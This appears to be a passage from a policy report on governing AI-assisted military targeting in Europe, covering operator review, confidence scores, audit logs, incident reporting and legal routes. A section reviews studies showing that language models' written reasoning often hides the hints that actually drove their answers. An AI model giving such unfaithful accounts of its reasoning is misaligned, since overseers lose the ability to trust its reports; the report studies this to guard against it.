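| Make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer | This kind of measure reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task | Participants who gave their own answer first still often reversed it |
| Give reviewers accurate test results | Cadets relied more on advisers described as well tested | Whether they would spot exaggerated results |
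| Train reviewers | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians | Whether training was the reason |

The case for a fixed minimum review period rests partly on argument rather than direct evidence. There is evidence that haste does harm, but none of these experiments tested a compulsory pause for people approving targets. Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, so longer explanations are not a safe substitute for a minimum review period.

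The case for giving reviewers the authority to refuse a target, and protecting them from punishment for doing so, rests almost entirely on argument rather than experiments. None of these experiments gave participants a commander who wanted a quick approval or a career that a refusal might harm. The argument is still good, since an officer who notices an error but cannot act on it protects nobody. An army could test it by planting false targets in exercises, putting some reviewers under a superior who demands speed, and counting how many false targets each group refuses.

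## What must be disclosed, and to whom

A reviewer can catch an error only if the screen shows the evidence that would reveal it. Commanders, investigators, parliaments, the public and other states also need information about military AI, but they need different information, and an army can trust them with different secrets. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties Annex* (2025), which accompanies the TAID white paper, defines transparency as communicating "appropriate information" about a system, such as its goals, known limitations and training methods. It does not specify what is appropriate for whom, and the table suggests an answer.

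| Audience | What they should receive | When | What the army may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The evidence behind a recommendation, its date, and how often similar recommendations are right | With each recommendation | An informant's name, but not doubts about the informant's reliability |
| Commander | Tested limits, error rates, changes to the model, and the number of refusals | Before authorising the system, after each update and during use | The supplier's code |
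| Investigator | The full log, the model version and the test results | As soon as an inquiry starts | Nothing relevant, if the investigator has security clearance |
| Parliament | Incidents, error rates and the conditions set by legal reviews | Every year and after a serious incident | Plans for current operations |
| Public | What the army uses AI for, its rules, incident totals and how to complain | Every year | Details that would help an enemy evade or deceive a system |
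| Other states | Policies, limits on autonomy and notice of dangerous accidents | Regularly, and at once if an accident could look like an attack | Performance and locations |

### What a confidence score tells an operator

Küsters and Conradie want every AI recommendation to come with a confidence score, an estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be correct, and want operators to learn to interpret these scores. A score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 per cent of the recommendations scored at 80 per cent are correct.

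Even an operator who knows a system's error rates can badly misjudge how likely a flagged person is to be a lawful target. Suppose an army uses software to screen 10,000 people in a city for membership of an armed group, and 200 of them are lawful targets. The software flags 90 per cent of the lawful targets and 5 per cent of everyone else.

| | Lawful targets | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
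| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 people the software flags, 180 are lawful targets, so the chance that a flagged person is a lawful target is about 27 per cent. The supplier could still advertise an accuracy of 95 per cent, because the software classifies 9,490 of the 10,000 people correctly. Software that flagged nobody would be 98 per cent accurate, because only 200 of the 10,000 are lawful targets.

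The operator needs to see that only about 27 per cent of the people flagged are lawful targets. Humanitarian law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so a flag of this kind could justify a closer look but never an attack. If a separate check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would also flag 162 of the 180 lawful targets and about 25 of the 490 others. About 87 per cent of the people flagged twice would then be lawful targets. The second check would add much less if it relied on the same phone records.

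The share of flags that are correct also depends on where the army uses the software. In a district where only 20 of 10,000 people were lawful targets, it would flag 18 of them and 499 others, so fewer than 4 per cent of its flags would be correct. An army rarely knows how many fighters live in a district. The display should therefore show a range for this share, based on low and high estimates of their number, and show those estimates too.

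Showing people a score does not necessarily improve their decisions. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5 per cent of its errors, and people who also saw a probability corrected 35 per cent. But the second group agreed less often with the AI's correct answers, and overall accuracy stayed almost the same, at 47 per cent against 48.5 per cent. An officer can use a score to judge that a group of recommendations needs care, but not to identify which of them are wrong.

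### Whether a model's stated reasoning is its real reasoning

Küsters and Conradie also want targeting systems to show their reasoning to authorised supervisors in real time, which they consider feasible with current technology. Many language models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) describes the idea behind such explanations, which is that if people cannot follow what happens inside a complex system, a suitable account of its behaviour might serve instead. That works only if the account is faithful, meaning it reflects what actually produced the answer.

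To test this, Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models available to download or through their developers' online services. He added hints, such as a user's suggestion of the right answer, and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's choice. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of those cases, depending on the model. The average for users' suggestions was 53.9 per cent. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers, so a person who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

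These rates are uncertain. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. But the problem still matters for targeting. Suppose an intelligence file contains a note that a colonel already believes a house is a command post. A language model recommends attacking the house and cites the antennas and phone traffic there as reasons. If the note drove the recommendation, the operator will think she has independent support for the colonel's view when the model has only repeated it.

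Other research is more favourable to stated reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict how it would respond to a changed question. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies finding that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. An operator can therefore trust reasoning that combines ten reports into a timeline more than reasoning that justifies a judgement the model could have made without it.

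Even faithful reasoning might not help a person notice an error. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked secondary-school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult science and mathematics questions that most of them could not solve. Half the answers were wrong. The table shows the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers that people accepted, calculated from the study's accuracy figures.

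| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this better for one-sided explanations than for full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only two. Each group had just 25 people, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, people accepted the fewest errors when given arguments for and against the answer, and this result matters more where accepting an error can kill someone. On the law school questions, explanations written by a language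 model raised accuracy to 72.5 per cent, yet people still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

A targeting display should therefore show the case against attacking each target as well as the case for it, next to the original images and reports. An army that also wants the model's full reasoning must ask for it in the contract, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic normally show users only summaries of it.

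### Testing an explanation by changing the input

The most direct way to find out what drives a recommendation is to change the input and run the system again. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated version of this method. In one case, a model misdescribed the numbers that a short program could produce. It made this error in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which showed that the original names had caused the error.

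An army could do the same with the colonel's note. If the model recommended the attack in 27 of 30 runs with the note and in 4 of 30 without it, the recommendation would depend mainly on the note, regardless of the written reasoning. A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues involved 5 to 15 such experiments and cost about $1 to $2, so an army could afford to test thousands of recommendations before a system entered service. During an operation, the software could automatically rerun the model without the inputs most likely to bias its recommendation, such as senior officers' opinions.

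Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read the activity inside a model. None helped another AI system predict what a change to the input would do. The tests used fairly small models and mostly ordinary conversations, so the result may not hold for every system. But a supplier who offers such a tool as proof of transparency should have to show that it predicts the model's behaviour.

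### Neutral presentation

Küsters and Conradie propose a rule against wording that encourages deference because language models present even wrong answers in fluent, confident prose. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier findings that even incorrect explanations often make an AI seem more reliable, and that people who view AI favourably rely on it too much.

The software should give an officer details she can check, such as "Three of five features match, a tarpaulin hides the rear, and the image is 40 minutes old", instead of a bare conclusion such as "This is clearly a launcher". It should also make the approval and refusal buttons equally prominent and preselect neither.

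A rule against "persuasive language" would be hard to enforce because people disagree about what persuades. An army could instead show two groups of officers the same wrong recommendations, worded differently for each group, and keep the wording that led fewer officers to approve them. It would also have to check that this wording did not lead officers to reject more correct recommendations.

### What a commander needs to know

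A commander needs to see patterns that no single operator can see. In the screening example, testing suggests that 490 of the 670 flags are wrong. If officers have refused only 100, about 390 people who are not lawful targets have passed the review, and the commander should stop using the list. She could not learn this from any individual recommendation, even a well-explained one.

The commander also needs to know when the system has left its tested conditions. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* points out that uncertainty about how a weapon functions can limit how an army may use it. If fog makes the software unreliable, the system should alert the commander when fog arrives, because a warning in a manual is not enough. She should have decided beforehand whether to restrict the system or switch it off.

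### Audit logs for investigators

An audit log is a protected record of inputs, outputs and human decisions that an investigator can use to reconstruct an event. The European Defence Agency's annex lists logging, documentation and regular audits among the ways to make a system traceable, but it does not specify what a targeting log should contain.

| Log entry | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
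| Each input, with its source and date | Was the record of this building out of date? |
| The version of the model and software | Had the army tested this version? |
| The output, its score and what the system filtered out | Did the software hide a nearby school or hospital? |
| What the screen displayed | Could the officer have seen the mistake? |
| Each decision, with its time and reasons | Who approved the attack, and after how long? |
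| The result of the attack and any later correction | Did the army learn that it had hit the wrong target? |

The dispute over the Minab school shows how useful a complete log would be. In April 2026 Küsters and Conradie wrote that it appeared "increasingly certain" that Claude, running within Maven, had identified the school as a target. They relied on an online essay and a newspaper article. The officials who described the Pentagon's investigation instead traced the error to an old military record. A complete log would show whether a language model processed that record, what it added, and what the staff saw.

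The log must also be protected against tampering. One method uses hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The annex recommends hashes for checking that nobody has altered a model. In a log, each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the army should regularly send the latest one to an outside body. That body would learn nothing about the targets but could later prove that the log had been altered.

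Küsters and Conradie's term "tamper-proof" is a little too strong, since this method only makes tampering detectable. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, so the software should create log entries automatically and withhold target recommendations if the log has stopped working.

### A ban on systems that nobody can reconstruct

Küsters and Conradie suggest banning what they call "human-beyond-the-loop" systems, which select targets autonomously and whose actions nobody can later reconstruct or check for compliance with humanitarian law. Any targeting system would need, at a minimum, a tamper-proof log before it could be used. The proposal avoids the argument about how to define autonomy, because an inspector can check whether a usable log exists.

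The ban would depend heavily on what "reconstruct" means. Küsters and Conradie describe a banned system as one whose reasoning is neither logged nor something investigators can interpret. If the law required a reliable explanation of why a language model produced each output, research on faithfulness suggests that perhaps no current model would pass. Elsewhere they say a banned system lacks an audit trail linking its outputs to human decisions. Armies could provide such a trail now, so requiring one is the better basis for a ban. An inspector could test this by picking three old recommendations and asking a team to rebuild, from the log alone, what each officer saw and did.

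Attack drones are a difficult case because they destroy their own computers on impact, and jamming may stop them from transmitting. A strict ban could outlaw a drone that lost its link only for the last ten seconds of an approach. The law could instead accept a record of the launch decision, the limits set by the operator and the last image received. But a drone that searched for its own target for half an hour without a link would leave no record of how it chose that target, which is the most important choice, so the ban should cover it.

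A good log does not make an attack lawful. An army could record in perfect detail how it approved hundreds of wrong targets.

### Reporting incidents, on the model of civil aviation

A log helps only if somebody examines it and others learn from the findings. Küsters and Conradie propose that the European Commission set up a mandatory system for reporting errors in AI-assisted military operations. Their model is *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), a binding law on incidents in civil aviation. It does not apply to military aircraft.

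| Question | Civil aviation | Küsters and Conradie's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers, ground staff and the organisations they work for | Member states; the proposal does not say which soldiers |
| What do they report? | Events that may pose a significant risk to safety, even if nobody was hurt | Targeting errors caused wholly or partly by an AI system's output |
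| To whom? | Usually the employer, then a national authority, which passes the data to a central EU database | A body under the European Defence Agency, or a new EU body with security clearance |
| How quickly? | Within 72 hours of learning of the event, with a further 72 hours for the organisation | Not specified |
| What follows? | If there is a risk, a first analysis within 30 days and normally a final one within three months | An analysis of the incident, without a stated deadline |
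| Who can see the data? | Safety regulators and investigators; manufacturers, airlines and others on request | Parliamentary oversight bodies, and researchers in redacted form |

Member states would record errors in a shared, anonymised database and, where possible, include details of the system's training data. Suppose an army destroys a lorry that its software had identified as a missile launcher, and drone footage later shows that it was carrying grain. The officer who sees the footage would report the error to a safety office outside her chain of command. That office would examine the log, find that the software confused a grain chute with a launch tube, and warn every unit using the software. The shared database would let other countries with the same software check for the same fault.

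The phrase "caused by an AI system's output" could let armies avoid reporting, because almost every error also has a human cause. A ministry could attribute the Minab strike entirely to an old database record and report nothing. The duty to report should instead apply whenever an attack harms the wrong people or objects and AI helped to select the target. The investigation can then determine the cause. Reports from hospitals, aid organisations and bereaved families should also be able to start the process, because they may learn what was hit before the army does.

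The reporting system should also cover errors that officers catch in time. The aviation regulation is based partly on experience that smaller incidents often precede accidents. If 30 officers had each rejected a grain lorry as a target in the month before the strike, their reports could have prevented it.

Fear of punishment is the main obstacle to honest reporting. Under the aviation regulation, employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains, and national databases may not record anyone's name. States may not bring proceedings over unintentional breaches they know about only from a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk, and national criminal law can override the ban on proceedings.

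Armies could copy most of this, but not the principle that the information must never be used to attribute blame, because states have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes. A confidential safety report must not be used to conceal one. One solution is to forbid the use of an officer's own report against her in disciplinary proceedings while leaving the log, the footage and other witnesses available to prosecutors. The safety office would have to refer any sign of a deliberate or reckless attack to the prosecutors.

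The evidence from aviation is encouraging but limited. The European Commission reviewed the regulation after five years and found that reports had become more frequent and more complete. It also found that the "just culture" rules, which protect people who report, were difficult to apply. Armies will probably find such rules harder to apply than airlines do in peacetime, because a report may concern civilian deaths and the reporter's own superior.

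Secrecy is the other obstacle. If only one country uses a particular system, removing names and coordinates may not hide which country made a mistake. States could keep the logs and footage and send the central body only a description of the fault, the conditions in which it occurred and the remedy. Staff with clearance could inspect the original files if a description seemed incomplete.

### A repository of risks

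The European Defence Agency's TAID white paper proposes a less demanding arrangement, a European AI Risk Repository for Defence. It would sort risks by use, describe their possible effects and suggest remedies. Its managers would update it with experience from real projects. A typical entry might warn that software trained on daylight images performs badly at night, whereas an incident report would record that the software mistook a particular grain lorry for a launcher, and how the officer came to approve the attack.

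Ministries would probably accept the repository sooner because it would not have to reveal anyone's failures. But the white paper does not require anyone to supply information, and it does not protect people who do. Without incident reports, the repository could list every plausible risk and still not show which ones were killing people. The EU could start with the repository, then use incident reports to add how often each risk occurred.

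### What parliaments and the public should learn

National parliaments can question ministers and withhold money, but they need technical help to judge the answers. Küsters and Conradie also want the European Parliament's security and defence committee to hire specialists in military AI and arrange classified briefings with defence ministries. Their model is the German parliamentary panel that oversees the intelligence services. The committee would publish a yearly assessment of whether member states' military AI is under meaningful human control.

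The briefings would be voluntary, a serious weakness because the ministry with the most to hide could decline. The committee could at least publish the names of the states that refused. It would also need figures, such as how many recommendations each system made and how many of them officers rejected. The committee could not judge from a general assurance that "humans remain in control" whether those humans had caught any errors.

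Most of what states now publish about military AI concerns procedure. The UK MoD has published the directive in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* and reported on its implementation. Several other European states have described their weapons review procedures to researchers. These disclosures show how states check systems but not what the checks found. *Trust by Design?* (Marijan, 2025) notes that much of what the public knows about decision-support systems in war comes from journalists.

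The aviation regulation is also a practical model. It requires each member state to publish a safety review at least once a year, with anonymised totals, trends and the action the state has taken. A military version could list the types of AI in use, the number of incidents, the completed investigations and the changes that followed.

Error totals alone could mislead, because the most careful army may report the most errors. Suppose one army checks all 1,000 of its AI recommendations and finds 12 errors, while another checks only 100 of its 1,000 and finds three. The second army reports fewer errors, but 3 per cent of the recommendations it checked were wrong, compared with 1.2 per cent for the first. Each review should therefore state how many recommendations the army checked and how it chose them.

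### Disclosure to other states

States can also disclose information to rivals as a confidence-building measure. Marijan gives the example of an autonomous drone that strays out of its permitted area because of a classification error. The neighbouring state might take it for the start of an attack and have only minutes to respond. If the two governments had agreed on a secure channel and a format for reporting such accidents, the state operating the drone could quickly explain what had happened.

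Küsters and Conradie make a similar proposal, based on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. States would notify each other of targeting errors involving AI and work together to find the cause. Telling an enemy about a stray drone serves both sides' interest in avoiding war, but a government has much less reason to admit that its software had misidentified a target. Küsters and Conradie acknowledge that states have a strong interest in hiding such failures. Warnings about accidents are therefore a more realistic first step.

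Marijan also recommends voluntary annual reports on military AI policies, types of systems, safety measures and accidents, perhaps in a registry run by the United Nations. Romansky, who works at the think tank HCSS, would go further and invest in an oversight body that works mainly with information (HCSS, 2025). Marijan expects that other states would feel pressure to join as more took part. They might, but they could also read the reports without submitting their own. Participants could publish their general policies and reserve more detailed exchanges for states that reciprocate.

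Küsters and Conradie also propose that developers publish the results of standard tests of how their models behave in military crises. They concede that developers could stage the results. Such disclosures can reduce misunderstandings between states that want to avoid them, but they do not enable a state to check whether a rival is telling the truth.

### The objection that disclosure helps an enemy

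Some disclosures would help an enemy. If an army published that its software could not detect missile batteries under fresh branches, the enemy would cover its batteries with them. Disclosing the model itself would be worse, because the enemy could test thousands of disguises on it until one worked. The European Defence Agency's annex therefore lists confidentiality and protection against reverse engineering, alongside transparency, among the properties of trustworthy military AI.

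A central database of failures would also be an attractive target for spies. Reports that look harmless individually could be dangerous together, since ten incidents in fog would reveal a weakness that a single incident might not. The aviation regulation already denies outside parties direct access to its database for security reasons, and a military database would need much stronger protection.

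But most of the information in the first table would be of little use to an enemy. Knowing that an officer must see two independent sources, or that an army investigated 12 incidents last year, would not help an enemy hide a launcher. An army could safely publish much of the rest after a delay. For example, it could disclose a fault once it had corrected it, as software companies often do with security flaws. An independent reviewer should decide whether the danger has passed, because a ministry may also want to keep a fault secret to avoid embarrassment.

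Secrecy has military disadvantages too. If one European army hides a fault that makes its software mistake allied vehicles for hostile ones, another army using the same software may learn of the fault only after killing allied troops. Secrecy can also leave an army unable to prove that it acted properly, as in the dispute over Lavender.

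## Which legal instruments could carry the norms

The EU's treaties limit what rules on logs, review times or disclosure each institution may adopt. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states. It does not exempt armies from all EU law, but it does not give the EU power to act either. To act, the EU needs a legal basis in another treaty article, which also determines who votes and whether a court can review the result.

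### What the EU may do

Rules on targeting would fit most naturally into the common foreign and security policy, which includes defence. But the European Union's *Common Provisions* normally requires unanimity in this field, excludes legislative acts and leaves the Court of Justice almost no jurisdiction. Some foreign policy decisions need only a majority, but none with military implications. A legislative act is a law, such as the AI Act, that Parliament and the Council of ministers normally adopt together. In defence the Council can adopt only decisions, which may bind governments but which Parliament does not vote on.

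The EU has much stronger powers over its market and its industry. These come from the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two main treaties. Article 114 lets legislators replace differing national rules that hinder trade with common ones, and Article 173 lets them support industry but not harmonise national laws. Under both articles, the Commission proposes a law, Parliament votes on it, and the Council needs only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

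Legislators have based most EU defence law on these economic powers. The European Defence Fund is based on the treaty articles on industry and research, and the 2009 directive on defence procurement on those on the internal market. The treaties also bar the EU budget from funding military operations, which helps explain why the Fund pays for development but not use.

Article 346 allows a state to depart from market rules by taking the measures it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in the production of arms or trade in them. The exception covers products the Council listed in 1958, including fire-control equipment. The Court requires a state to justify each use, but governments would certainly try to use the exception against a law on targeting software.

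The EU can regulate military AI as a product far more easily than it can regulate how armies fight. For example, it could probably require targeting software on the European market to keep a log and show the date of each image. Requiring a Polish officer to wait five minutes before approving a target would be a rule about a military operation, which the EU probably could not impose.

### A separate regulation or an annex to the AI Act

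Küsters and Conradie want a regulation on how member states use AI in targeting. They acknowledge that it would need "an independent treaty basis" but do not name one, and there may not be one. The security policy chapter of the EU treaties excludes legislation, and Article 114 covers the internal market. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because it did too little to remove obstacles to trade. A regulation on how officers approve air strikes would be much more vulnerable to the same challenge.

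Legislators could save part of the proposal by turning it into product law, which is closer to what Torregrosa Basco recommends. Confidence scores, neutral wording and logs are software features, but operator training is not. A minimum review period falls in between. The law could require every product to include a timer that blocks early approval, but the army would choose its length and could set it to zero.

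To regulate the use of military AI itself, the EU member states would probably have to change the treaties, and all 27 would have to ratify the change. The last major revision, the Treaty of Lisbon, took two years to enter into force after leaders signed it in December 2007, partly because Irish voters at first rejected it.

The legal case for product law would be stronger if member states first passed conflicting national laws. If Belgium required logs in one format and Germany in another, a company selling to both armies would face the kind of obstacle Article 114 is meant to remove.

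As an alternative, Küsters and Conradie suggest a military annex to the AI Act. An annex cannot override Article 2(3), so legislators would have to amend that article too. The annex would have much the same limits as a separate regulation, because the Act rests mainly on Article 114. The annex's main advantage is speed, since the Act already contains definitions, duties and fines. Legislators passed the Digital Omnibus in about eight months, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

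The Omnibus left the AI Act's military exclusion in place, and only the Commission can propose another amendment. Removing the exclusion would also require governments to give up an exemption they wanted. Csernatoni writes in *The EU’s AI Power Play* (2025) that a coalition of member states led by France was the main force behind the Act's national security exemptions.

### A dual-use framework and funding conditions

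Csernatoni's framework for dual-use AI would combine risk tiers with a licensing system and common criteria for deciding which systems have potential military uses. It would also harmonise export controls and checks on final users. Under such a framework, French and Czech officials should classify the same image-recognition model the same way, so a company could not simply export it from the more lenient country.

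This proposal has a firmer legal basis than the first two, because the EU already regulates dual-use exports under its exclusive power over trade policy. Licences for sales within the EU would also need Article 114. The framework would bind companies but not armies, and it would leave out systems built only for war. Adopting it might also take a long time, since the last full revision of the dual-use export rules took from September 2016 to May 2021.

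Funding conditions are easier to adopt. The European Defence Fund's rule on autonomous weapons shows that governments will accept a limit on what the EU pays for. Legislators could add a condition requiring every project on decision-support software to deliver a working audit log and report the software's error rates to the participating ministries. The present Fund ends in 2027, so such a condition would fit best in the programme that follows it. The Commission could enforce the condition by withholding or recovering money, but a government that paid for its own system would be free to ignore it.

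### Agreements between governments, and national law

A Council decision could cover conduct that product law cannot, such as training, review periods and the right to refuse a target. Arms exports provide a precedent. EU governments adopted a voluntary code of conduct on them in 1998 and replaced it with a binding Common Position in 2008. Each state still decides on its own licences, and the EU Court does not review them. A decision on military AI would probably work similarly, except in the EU's own military missions, which the Council controls directly.

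One government can block such a decision. Under the treaty, a government can instead formally abstain, which lets the others go ahead without binding it. But the decision would then not protect civilians facing the abstaining country's army. A voluntary code would be easier still to adopt. The European Defence Agency's code on defence procurement took effect in 2006, and a binding directive followed three years later.

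NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under these principles, AI should be lawful, accountable, traceable, reliable and governable, and its users should try to reduce bias. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. The principles are political commitments and set no thresholds. Creutz, Javadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The EU and Military AI Governance* that NATO has the procedures to put such principles into practice through standards and planning. For example, a common log format would let investigators from two armies reconstruct a joint strike.

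Küsters and Conradie want EU states to push for binding NATO standards that would require meaningful human control before a system can be connected in joint operations. This would be a strong incentive, because a targeting system that cannot exchange data with allies is much less useful. But NATO decides by consensus, so the United States would have to agree, and each ally decides whether to apply a standard. Four EU states, Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, are not in NATO.

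National law is legally the simplest route. A parliament can regulate its own army's conduct in battle, and Article 4(2) protects its right to do so. Belgium banned anti-personnel mines in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, both before there was a treaty. The disadvantage is that the 27 parliaments might pass different laws, or most might pass none.

The times in the table are estimates, most of them drawn from these precedents.

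| Route | Who must agree | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate EU regulation on products | Parliament and a qualified majority of governments, after a Commission proposal | Companies, and ministries as buyers | National regulators, the Commission and the EU Court | 3 to 4 years |
| EU regulation on battlefield use | All 27 states, probably through treaty change, then the legislators | Armed forces | Depends on the new treaty | Probably 5 years or more |
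| AI Act annex, with a change to Article 2(3) | As for a regulation on products | Suppliers, and armies only in part | Market surveillance authorities | 1 to 3 years |
| Dual-use framework | As for a regulation on products | Developers and exporters | National licensing authorities | 3 to 5 years |
| Funding conditions | As for a regulation on products | Companies that take the money | The Commission | In time for 2028 |
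| Council decision | All 27 governments, though some may abstain | States that do not formally abstain | Mostly each state itself | 1 to 10 years |
| Code of conduct | The governments that want it | Nobody, legally | Pressure from other governments | Under 2 years |
| NATO standard | All 32 allies, then each one separately | Allies that adopt it | Each ally, with checks in joint exercises | Several years |
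| National law | One parliament | That country's forces | Its courts and parliamentary bodies | 1 to 3 years |
| International treaty | Each state that joins | Those states | Usually each state itself | 2030 or later |

No single legal instrument covers all the norms. The most promising combination would be product law to set requirements for the software, national law to set duties for officers, and a voluntary code to keep the national laws similar. A government could act without waiting for the EU.

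### The summit in A Coruña

The broadest political commitments on military AI have come from a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding text with 20 principles. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, these include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessments, robust testing and operator training. States would also share information on national oversight "where consistent with national security", so each government can decide how much to reveal.

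The official list of countries endorsing REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45, but more than 60 had endorsed the previous summit's text. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that it was the first of the three summit texts that neither the United States nor China endorsed. The declaration omitted three of the five main recommendations made by the summit's expert commission, including a permanent forum for dialogue and a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons. The summit ended with no indication of whether there would be another.

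Of the 27 EU members, 22 are on the list. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are not. The first four also left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines after deciding in 2025 that the threat from Russia was too great. The same concern may explain their absence, but Finland left the mine treaty too and still endorsed the A Coruña text. Defence Matters' *AI Warfare and Europe's Strategic Illusion* reports that strained transatlantic relations left some states unsure how far to align with Washington, which is another possible reason.

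Since five governments would not endorse a voluntary text, unanimous agreement on a binding Council decision looks unlikely. But the five could not block a product regulation on their own, because it would need only a qualified majority. They have about 11 per cent of the EU's population, and a blocking minority normally needs more than 35 per cent. Other governments might join them, since endorsing a declaration is much easier than accepting a law.

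### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly has addressed military AI as a whole, including decision-support systems. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted for the first resolution in 2024 and against the second in 2025. The second passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The other votes against it came from Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

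The resolution only arranged further talks, but the United States, explaining its vote, said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The talks took place over three days in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026) describes them as the first UN gathering on military AI and its implications for peace and security, and notes that the United States did not attend.

The Assembly also voted in 2025 to demand human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. France, Britain, Russia, the United States and five other states voted against. A European text that covered nuclear weapons would therefore probably lose France's support and fail to win unanimity.

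Talks on autonomous weapon systems, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have gone further. The convention has been ratified by 128 countries, and its members decide by consensus. In September 2026 the talks produced an agreed text defining lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Five months earlier, Küsters and Conradie had advised the EU to avoid the definition and seek agreement on disclosure and incident reporting instead, because disputes over autonomy had repeatedly stalled the talks. The agreed text weakens that reason for avoiding the definition.

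The convention's review conference in November 2026 then had to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Belgium and Ireland, proposed opening negotiations on rules. A month earlier, 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee. But CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the outcome. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028.

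Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the new mandate allows the expert group to recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Because of the consensus rule, any member could still block a binding protocol in 2028.

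Even if states adopted a protocol in 2028, it might not apply until about 2031. The convention's protocol on blinding laser weapons was adopted in 1995 and entered into force in 1998, after 20 states had accepted it. A new protocol would also probably leave out decision-support systems such as Maven.

If the talks fail, Küsters and Conradie want the EU to support negotiations under the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The Arms Trade Treaty came about this way, seven years after the Assembly's first resolution on it. Enough states would probably vote in favour, because the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records 164 votes for that year's resolution and 6 against. But the states with the most advanced weapons could refuse to join the treaty.

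Experts had doubts about Europe's influence even before these setbacks. Creutz and colleagues surveyed 479 researchers and other specialists in late 2023. About 73 per cent thought the EU was willing to build a coalition for global rules on military AI, but only 51 per cent thought it could. Respondents most often named the United States as the EU's main partner, which would be a much less obvious choice now.

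### Whether limits on Europe alone help its rivals

Defence Matters makes a blunt case against European norms, arguing that Europe writes rules while the United States and China develop the weapons, and that "norms without enforcement rarely constrain rivals". Creutz and colleagues, who favour international rules, agree that one-sided limits make no political or military sense for any state.

Suppose a European army and a Russian army find each other's missile launchers at the same moment. If the European officer must review the target for five minutes and the Russian officer needs only one, the Russians fire first. The European army then loses a launcher and perhaps its crew because of a rule that has not made the Russian army any more careful.

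Defence Matters also claims that arms control succeeds only after the main competitors have reached parity, as it did with nuclear weapons. The ban on blinding lasers is a counterexample, because states agreed to it before any army had used them widely. But blinding lasers offered a small military advantage, whereas governments expect a very large one from AI. Küsters and Conradie add that a state that believes it is ahead has less reason to accept limits.

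CIGI's *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (2024) argues more generally that norms affect what states do if the norms are adoptable, verifiable and enforceable. Rules on military AI now have difficulty meeting all three conditions because the leading powers are reluctant to adopt such rules, software is hard to inspect, and nobody has the authority to punish violations.

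Under Article 51(8) of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions. For example, a European officer must still verify targets after an enemy bombs a hospital.

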